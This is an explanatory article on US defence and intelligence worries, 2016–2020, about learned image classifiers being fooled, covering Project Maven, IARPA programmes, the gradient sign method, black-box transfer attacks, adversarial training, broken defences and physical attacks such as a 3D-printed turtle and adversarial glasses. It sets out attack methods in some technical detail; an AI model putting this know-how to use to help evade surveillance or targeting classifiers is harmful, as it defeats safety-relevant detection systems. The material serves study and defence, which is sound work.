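# Military and intelligence concern about the vulnerability of machine learning, 2016–2020

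## What learned classifiers are and why defence agencies wanted them by 2017

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Between 2016 and 2020 it became a security worry for the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies because they were about to depend on systems that an opponent could manipulate, and nobody knew how to prevent this. Most of these systems sorted images, video or speech into categories. University and company researchers were publishing ways to defeat them while the Pentagon was preparing to send them to a war zone.

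### Learning from labelled examples

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using rules learned from labelled examples. To build one for photographs, engineers supply many thousands of images, each tagged with a word such as "truck" or "building", and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the tags. The classifier can then tag new photographs.

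Neural networks were the classifiers that most interested the military. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gave defence officials a primer on them. JASON is an independent panel of scientists, mostly academics, that advises the US government on technical questions.

A neural network consists of units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the results and a constant: z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, commonly max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. Without this function, many layers could compute only a weighted sum of the inputs, which a single layer could do alone. The first layer holds the picture, with one neuron for each pixel or each colour value of a pixel. The last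 layer has one neuron per category, and a final formula converts their values into positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities, such as 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 spread over the other categories.

The weights start out as random numbers. For each training example, the network computes an output a, and an error function such as E = ½(y − a)² measures how far a is from the correct answer y. Engineers use the derivative ∂E/∂w to find the direction in which a small change to each weight w would reduce the error. They then change the weight by −η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the step size. In practice, they average these changes over a few dozen examples at a time and go through the whole collection dozens of times.

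The basic method dates from the 1980s, but according to JASON it lacked large collections of labelled data and fast enough hardware. Both had arrived by 2012, when a neural network won ImageNet, an annual competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. By JASON's figures, the error rate for automatic image captioning fell from 25% in 2011 to about 3% in 2015, compared with roughly 5% for people.

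### What a test score leaves out

Engineers normally measure error rates like these by dividing their labelled examples at random into three groups. They train the network on the first, use the second to tune settings such as the step size, and set aside the third, the test set, until the end. Test accuracy is the share of test examples the finished network classifies correctly. Because the network was not trained on those examples, a high score shows that it has done more than memorise its training data.

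The score is an estimate of how often the network will be right on further inputs from the same source. JASON pointed out that it can mislead a military buyer because the examples may not resemble the real world closely enough, and because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

A classifier's test accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so it can overstate how reliable the classifier will be against an opponent who looks for inputs it gets wrong. If a classifier gets 99 of every 100 test images right, the chance of an error on another image from the same source is about one in a hundred, provided nobody has interfered with the image. But someone who wants to hide a missile launcher needs to find only one way of painting or covering it that the classifier gets wrong, and can then use that method every time.

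A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of 3 million numbers. Nearly all such lists look like random noise, and only a tiny fraction are recognisable photographs. A test set samples only from that fraction, but the network produces an answer for any list, including those no camera would record.

Engineers also cannot find the inputs a classifier will get wrong by reading its program. The rules of ordinary software are written in its code, whereas a neural network has millions of weights, none of which means much on its own. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the research organisation CNA, gave the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. None of its programmers could state the rules by which it chose its moves. Ilachinski expected military systems built with similar methods to have the same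 problem, and sometimes to behave unpredictably.

### The Third Offset Strategy

The Pentagon wanted these systems anyway, first of all because of Russia and China. "Offset" is its word for making up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of using it, instead of matching the opponent tank for tank. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, described the history in a speech in Brussels (Work, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). In the 1950s the United States countered the Soviet Union's larger armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. The threat to use them stopped being believable once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, and from the mid-1970s the United States turned to precision-guided conventional weapons and the sensors and networks that direct them.

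According to Ilachinski, the department announced a third offset in November 2014. Work (2015) made the case for it in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, arguing that the second offset was wearing off. Russia and China were both spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons. Artificial intelligence and autonomy were meant to restore the lead. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work summarised the idea as a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

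The first of the plan's five parts was learning machines. Work wanted them to find early signs of covert aggression, such as Russia's in Ukraine, in masses of data, and to react where people are too slow, as in missile and cyber defence. The other four parts were machines that help commanders decide, aids for the individual soldier, joint operations by crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that can keep operating under cyber attack and jamming. Work insisted that only humans should decide to use lethal force, though he allowed an exception for machines that defend against incoming attacks. He expected the 2017 budget to include about $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

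Work conceded in the same speech that many in the department doubted whether anyone could protect a network of this sort. He had in mind the familiar threats of cyber attack, electronic warfare and the loss of GPS. A learned classifier adds another threat, because an opponent can defeat it by controlling what appears in front of the camera, without breaking into any system.

The third offset also differed from the second in the source of its technology. In the 1970s the United States could count on the Soviet Union being unable to follow it into advanced electronics. This time the tools were commercial and, as Work said in Brussels, any adversary would have access to them. Work worried that rivals would quickly copy American systems. Open tools also let a rival practise attacks. JASON suggested that the department could take public image networks and retrain only their top few layers. This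 would save much effort, but it would leave most of the network available for anyone to download and study.

China had similar aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress, described Chinese plans to apply artificial intelligence to large stores of intelligence data and use it to recommend actions to commanders. In July 2017, China's government had published a strategy for leading the field by 2030.

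### Targets and unwatched video

Engineers had worked for decades on automatic target recognition, one of the oldest military uses for a classifier, in which software finds tanks, launchers or ships in sensor data. JASON explained that engineers using the older approach built and measured careful models of each target and coded the results by hand, and that they struggled to predict which harmless objects the software would confuse with targets, because each of those objects needed a model too. With machine learning, they could collect many pictures of targets and non-targets, let the training procedure find the boundary between them, and retrain when a new target appeared.

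The more pressing need in 2017 was for help with routine analysis, because drones and satellites were recording far more than people could watch. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that a single drone could produce many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Nobody looked at most of the data. Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's effort on the problem, dismissed the idea of adding 1,000 more analysts as unrealistic.

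That effort was Project Maven, which Work founded on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), starting with software to detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. Work wanted results in 90-day sprints and put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said that summer in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the software was to recognise 38 classes of object. The hope was that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work.

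Maven moved quickly by Pentagon standards. It began with six people, none of them an expert in artificial intelligence, and cost about $70 million. People had to label more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. Allen reported that analysts began using the first algorithms on real drone missions in early December 2017. The Congressional Research Service counted 10 initial sites, with 30 planned by mid-2018.

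Outside experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Maven's first task, counting cars, fits that description. Cukor said that artificial intelligence would not be selecting targets any time soon, but the Congressional Research Service described the same software as identifying hostile activity "for targeting". The two accounts are compatible, since software can flag a vehicle and leave the decision to a person, but that person then starts from whatever the software has flagged or missed. Allen noted that drone footage can also help establish whether someone is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. The stakes were low because of Maven's first task, and they would rise if the technology spread.

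### The research agencies

Maven bought and adapted existing technology. Other bodies researched new methods, and in 2018 the Congressional Research Service found that they had only loose central oversight. The Defense Department's unclassified spending on artificial intelligence was just over $600 million in the 2016 fiscal year.

The best known of these bodies is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays companies and universities to attempt risky projects of possible military value. Two of its programmes at the time, ARC and BLADE, aimed to develop electronic warfare equipment that could learn to counter an unfamiliar enemy signal during a mission. The Army Research Laboratory is the Army's own scientific laboratory, and its Army Research Office funds basic research outside the Army, mostly at universities.

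IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does for the intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the armed forces. Its director at the time, Jason Matheny, described it in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a public conversation at Harvard. IARPA has no researchers of its own and instead funds work at more than 500 universities, companies and laboratories. Most of that work is done in the open, and IARPA expects to wait five to ten years for results.

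Several IARPA programmes depended on learned classifiers, including Janus, which dealt with face recognition. The Durango Herald reported, from documents IARPA had released, that Janus would start in April 2014 and run for four years. Face recognition software then worked best on posed, frontal photographs like those in passports. IARPA's own description of the programme, *Janus*, set the goal of recognising people in ordinary video and snapshots, despite changes in age, pose, lighting and expression, by combining every available view of a face.

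Speaking at Harvard, Matheny described other programmes. Finder used the skyline, buildings, rocks and plants in a photograph to work out where it was taken. Aladdin searched videos posted online for bomb-making lessons and martyrdom messages, which the people posting them do not label as such. Babel and Material were for speech recognition and translation in languages too small to interest internet companies. Matheny said they had cut the time needed to train a system for a new language from between nine and twelve months to a week. He called this an improvement of about two orders of magnitude, though it is nearer forty- or fiftyfold. Mercury looked for signs of military mobilisation or terrorism in intercepted communications. Its analysts would not trust a forecast unless they could see the evidence behind it.

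In nearly all these cases, the people under observation would prefer the software to fail. A bomb-maker who uploads a lesson wants it to go unrecognised, whereas someone who uploads a holiday photograph seldom cares whether a program can identify the beach. The Congressional Research Service cited an expert who doubted that companies had much incentive to build systems for opponents who bluff and deceive, because most commercial products encounter few of them. On that view, the agencies could buy accurate systems from industry but would themselves have to pay to make them resistant to attack.

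By the time Maven's software reached the field, specialists were publicly discussing the weaknesses of learned classifiers. Allen raised two in the same article that praised the project, and Matheny spoke of three. An opponent can fool a finished classifier with an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. Matheny said that making an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus was by then a "parlor trick" among computer science undergraduates. An opponent who can tamper with the training examples can corrupt the classifier before anyone uses it, which is called data poisoning. An outsider can also use model inversion to reconstruct information about the training data from the trained model, so a classifier trained on secret data has to be kept secret too.

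## How small changes to an input make a classifier fail

Spammers were defeating classifiers long before anyone worried that disguised tanks might do the same. Email filters in the early 2000s added up a weight for each word, so a spammer could lower the total by padding a message with harmless words. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington analysed this as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that gets a message through and the filter's designer tries to anticipate it.

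Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could calculate the change needed to fool a classifier instead of guessing it, and tried their method on software that detects malicious PDF files. Late that year Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and colleagues reported the same weakness in neural networks that classified photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stated that people could not see the difference between the original ImageNet pictures and the altered ones. The same altered picture often fooled several networks, even when they had different designs or had learned from different examples. But finding each altered picture took a slow numerical search, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) called impractical.

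### The gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, using the same kind of derivative as training does. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error, the attacker leaves them alone, works out how the error changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The perturbation η is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error. ∇ₓJ is the list of derivatives of the error, one for each number in the picture. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, so every number in the picture moves up or down by the same small amount ε. The adversarial example is x + η.

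The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier built at Google, gave "panda" a probability of 57.7%. Changing each pixel value by no more than ε = 0.007 made the network give "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%, although the two pictures look identical. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for pixels, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

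They also tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 for blank paper to 1 for ink. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A neural network without any defence got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ship and frog, the error rate was 87.15%. In both tests the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of more than 96%, so an analyst who double-checked only the uncertain answers would have missed most of these mistakes.

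### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the products, and a total above zero means "truck". A picture of a truck scores 1. An attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each of the 10,000 products falls by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the score falls by 2, to −1, and the classifier no longer reports a truck.

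If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, too little to matter. For n inputs, a deliberate change has about √n times the effect of a random one of the same size. That ratio is 100 in this example and about 1,700 for a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which contains 3 million numbers.

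This is also why a high test score does not reveal this weakness. Camera noise is close to random, so it almost never lines up with the weights. A classifier can tolerate a lot of it and still fail against a much smaller change that someone has calculated. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adding random noise to the training pictures as a defence, but the networks still got 86% to 90% of adversarial examples wrong, about as many as a network with no defence. Combining twelve separately trained networks hardly helped either. An attack designed for the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%.

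A neural network computes many weighted sums, one in each neuron. The function max(0, z) leaves every positive sum unchanged, so small changes to the input change the network's output almost linearly. Engineers choose such functions because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same choice makes networks easy to attack, and their main evidence was that such a crude step works at all.

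### Attacking a classifier without seeing inside it

The gradient sign method is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs full knowledge of the model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can fool a model even when its weights are secret, as a defence agency's would be. They used a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. One of the researchers worked at the Army Research Laboratory.

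The researchers attacked online services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that trained a classifier on a customer's data and kept its workings hidden. They first sent a service 100 to 150 images of digits and recorded the labels it returned. They then trained their own network, the substitute, on these labeled images. For each image, they calculated which small change would most affect the substitute's output, made that change, and sent the new image to the service for a label. Each round doubled the collection and concentrated the new images where the label was most likely to change, since the substitute most needed to match the target there. After six rounds, they applied the gradient sign method to the substitute, whose weights they knew, and sent the resulting images to the service. This is a transfer attack, meaning an attack prepared on one model and used on another that the attacker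 cannot inspect.

MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the altered digits wrong, though it had been right on about 95% of ordinary ones. Amazon's got 96.19% wrong and Google's 88.94%, after only 800 queries each. Even a poor substitute worked in one test. The researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and ended with a substitute that read only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier still got 78.72% of its adversarial examples wrong. The substitute could also be a different kind of model from the target. Amazon's classifier, for example, was much simpler than a neural network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, studied transfer between different kinds of model in general.

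These were easy targets in some ways. Digits are simple, and the perturbation moved each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The rate was 64% to 69% on German traffic signs, where the researchers had trained the target themselves. At the services, they attacked only classifiers trained for their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes this Google service from Cloud Vision, the ready-made classifier that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data, and reports an attack on Cloud Vision as well.

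For defence agencies, the important result was that keeping a model secret does not protect it. Papernot and colleagues noted that an attacker with a separate set of labelled images of the same kind can train a substitute without querying the target. An opponent would seldom get the chance to send 800 images to a classifier that analyses drone video, but a foreign army can photograph its own vehicles from the air as often as it likes. If an agency built its classifier on a public network, as JASON had suggested, the opponent could start from the same one. Secrecy does prevent an attacker from knowing in advance whether a particular example will work, because the attacker cannot test it on the target. Nobody had yet shown, either, that changes to an image file would also work when made to a real vehicle and seen through a camera.

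### Adversarial training

The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it against their own one-step attack and cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that when the permitted perturbation was large, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to resist only that attack, and an attack that took several smaller steps defeated them completely.

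Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the error L as large as possible. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example all those that change no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case error as small as possible on average over all pictures x and their labels y.

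Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the researchers approximated it. They started from a random point inside S and took a series of small gradient-sign steps, moving the picture back into S whenever a step took it outside. They then trained the network on the result as an ordinary example. To check whether this search missed much worse perturbations, they restarted it 100,000 times on individual pictures. The errors it reached were all close to each other, which is good evidence that it did not, though a different kind of search might still find something worse.

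Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The defence also worked against transfer attacks. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier against perturbations as large as those they later used to attack it, their substitute method fooled it only 1.31% of the time. Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", although they called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

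Adversarial training takes more computing time than normal training because every step includes an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computing time as normal. The network also has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained this way sometimes put every picture in the same category. Adversarial training also makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. The same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training.

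Its main limitation is that it protects only against perturbations in S, or ones much like them. The digit network had trained against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that. Limiting the change to each pixel is only one way to define a small change. An opponent who covers part of a vehicle with a tarpaulin changes a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest alone, which is outside the set most researchers train against.

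### The failure of early defences

Other defences seemed to offer protection with less effort. One of the most prominent was defensive distillation, which several members of Papernot's group had proposed. It retrains a network so that its output barely reacts to small changes near the training examples, which leaves almost no gradient for an attacker to follow. Papernot and colleagues found that it stopped the gradient sign method when they applied the method directly to the defended network. But it failed against adversarial examples made using an undefended substitute, because the network still made the same mistakes and the defence had only hidden the gradients that attackers use to find them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also reported that distillation had only limited value against stronger attacks.

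*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that claimed to withstand white-box attacks, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless, whether or not their inventors had intended it. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

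Some of the defences passed the picture through a cleaning step with no usable derivative. Because the cleaned picture looks much like the original, the attackers ran the step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. Other defences altered the picture at random before classifying it, which made the gradient different each time, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few ran such long chains of computation that the derivatives shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables so that they no longer had to calculate derivatives back through the chain.

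These attacks cut the accuracy of the six broken defences to between 0% and 9% when tested without the adversarial training that some of them had added. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on digits, the easiest of the test collections. The two defences that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what its inventors had reported.

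Several of the broken defences had appeared to work very well in the papers that introduced them. A defender has to show that no attack works, but inventors tend to test their defences with existing attacks. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a buyer could look for. If a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or an attack that can change the picture without limit still sometimes fails, the attack is faulty and its failure is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

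### Robust image classifiers in 2026

Researchers have since agreed on standard tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each defended model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 75.28% of pictures right under attack and 93.6% without one, while the best ordinary classifier got 99.5% right without an attack. The best score under attack has risen from about 46% to 75% since Mądry's 2017 paper, with perturbations of practically the same size.

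ImageNet has larger photographs and is closer to practical use. Its usual test allows only half as large a change to each colour value. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four leading robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The classifiers were right on 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary pictures, and on 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack. An attacker who knows the model can still make even the best of the four wrong on more than a third of photographs, with changes that people can hardly see.

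| Test | Model | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, change of up to 8 steps | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, change of up to 8 steps | Most robust in Bunzel's survey, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, change of up to 4 steps | Most robust of four in Reznik and colleagues, 2026 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Making a classifier robust still reduces its accuracy. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models were on average 17.88 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers use newer designs and more training data. Robust models were on average 8.52 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. An agency using a robust model would have to accept this lower accuracy on every picture, including the great majority that nobody has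 tampered with.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, trained a range of CIFAR-10 models to see how the score under attack grows with network size and the amount of data. They used the results to train a model on 300 million synthetic pictures, which scored about 74%. But they projected that the score would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. People also scored around 90% on the attacked pictures in a small trial. The perturbation had changed about one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a score of 100% on this test would not be desirable.

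Training methods that need less computation have also improved. One-step methods need several times less than many-step ones, but they are prone to sudden collapses, in which the network stops resisting any attack except the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs and adds a safeguard that prevented collapse in all four runs tried. With the safeguard, a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than Mądry's much larger network in 2017.

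A robust classifier may still place the boundaries between categories differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two was right. Each classifier matched the human choice about half the time, but their average had to be 50%, because whenever one agreed with a person the other disagreed. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

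### Competing explanations

There is still no agreement on why classifiers have this weakness. Szegedy's group first suggested "blind spots", which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as small regions that random sampling seldom hits. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that isolated pockets could not explain why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, which would have their pockets in different places. They tested a deep network and a very simple linear classifier on the same altered digits. When both were wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow's group argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that similar training produces similar weights and therefore similar errors.

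Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They defined a feature as any quantity f(x) that a program can compute from a picture x. For two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to the picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can turn it against the classifier. An example might be a faint texture that most cat photographs share and no person notices.

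"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes two experiments. In the first, researchers altered photographs slightly until an ordinary network gave each one a chosen wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, and then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong answers as labels. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy, so the alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like in photographs. In the second, the researchers built a training set that kept mainly robust features, which remain predictive when an image is slightly altered. A network trained on it in the normal way was considerably resistant to attack.

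If they are right, the weakness comes from training for accuracy alone, which rewards a network for using any pattern that helps. This would also explain transfer, since different networks would learn the same patterns. It also fits the loss of accuracy that Bunzel measured, because a robust network has to give up information that helps it classify ordinary pictures.

Others doubt that non-robust features fully explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images from them alone, and it disputes that a network can. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples do not rely on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to the weights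 of a particular network. The distinction matters in practice because better training might remove a bug without reducing accuracy, whereas removing a useful feature always reduces it.

The newest explanation is that networks store features in a way that attackers can exploit. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Sharing does little harm on ordinary pictures, where only a few features are present at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker slightly changes many unrelated features, each of which slightly affects the feature under attack, and that these effects add up to a large one, as in the example with 10,000 inputs.

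In experiments on miniature networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 neurons, networks whose features shared neurons more, which is called superposition, were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. In a full-sized image classifier, researchers could show only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that a network can be vulnerable without it. The two leading explanations, superposition and non-robust features, may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so the remaining features have less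 need to share neurons. In an artificial data set whose non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

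## Whether the attacks work on physical objects and in the field

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. An opponent hiding a missile launcher has no access to the file and can change only the launcher and its surroundings. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups showed that altered objects can fool a classifier through an ordinary camera. But the groups mostly worked at short range and with classifiers whose weights they knew. The evidence that such attacks would work against drones and satellites is much weaker.

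### From the image file to the object

An attacker who alters a physical object rather than an image file cannot set each pixel value exactly, because light, the lens and the sensor all affect the image the classifier receives. The object's apparent size changes with distance and its apparent shape with the viewing angle. Sun and shade shift its colours, and from far enough away the camera blurs a fine pattern into a single tone. The gradient sign method alters the whole image, including the background, which this attacker cannot control. The attacker can also use only colours that a printer or paint can reproduce.

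In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured the error that printing alone introduces. They could fool a face recognition network every time by changing each pixel in a digital photograph of a face by only 1.7 levels on average. But when they printed a perturbation and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 levels, more than ten times the size of those changes.

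Some altered pictures still worked after being printed. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits the first physical attack to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, who in 2016 printed adversarial examples on paper and photographed them with a phone, but held the phone roughly square to the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested such pictures from a moving platform and found that they did not disrupt detection. The effect seemed to depend on the picture's apparent size, so a car would misread an altered stop sign only within a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make an example that worked from most viewpoints. If not, they expected the subject to become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

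### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way to make one. (Anish Athalye also led the work that broke the ICLR defences.) Their method puts the changing view into the calculation itself. The attacker looks for the pattern x′ that solves

max over x′ of E₍ₜ in T₎ [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the object's original colouring, and t is one combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting. T is the range of views the attacker expects, and E is the average over them. P is the probability that the classifier gives to y′, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The last term measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets.

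At every step the computer picks a batch of random views, works out how changing the colouring would affect the classifier's answer in each, and makes the change that most helps the attack on average. A change that helps from one angle and hurts from others mostly cancels out. For a solid object, the computer has to render the object from each new angle. In any one view, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours of points on the object's surface, so the derivatives are easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

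They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. A standard ImageNet classifier identified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It identified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It classified unaltered copies of both objects correctly.

This answered the question Lu's group had asked, but only for two objects and one classifier whose weights the attackers knew. Athalye and colleagues called the result conclusive proof of a practical concern for real-world systems, which two objects cannot establish. They also found that an attack that has to work from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, so an attacker who cannot predict where the camera will be has to accept a more visible pattern.

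### Glasses, stop signs and a sticker

Sharif's team had used a simpler version of the same idea a year earlier. They looked for a single pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the same person, and they penalised colours their printer could not produce and sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record badly. They confined the pattern to a pair of thick glasses frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture and cost about $0.22 to print.

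Three of the researchers tested the glasses by wearing them in photographs given to two networks, which they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people, themselves included. In five of six tests, the network failed to recognise the wearer in at least 97% of photographs. In the sixth, normal-sized frames never worked, but larger ones worked 80% of the time. That wearer was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

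Impersonating a specific person was harder. With targets chosen at random, the success rate was 100% in two tests, about 88% in two and about 16% in two. The two low rates fell to zero when Sharif and colleagues accepted only answers in which the network had reasonably high confidence, as someone using the system to control entry would. They took all the photographs at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. IARPA's Janus programme was meant to work on ordinary video, where none of these conditions holds. The team also fooled Face++, a commercial service whose workings they could not see, after an average of 25 to 134 queries per attempt, but they did this by adding the glasses to digital photographs, without testing physical glasses.

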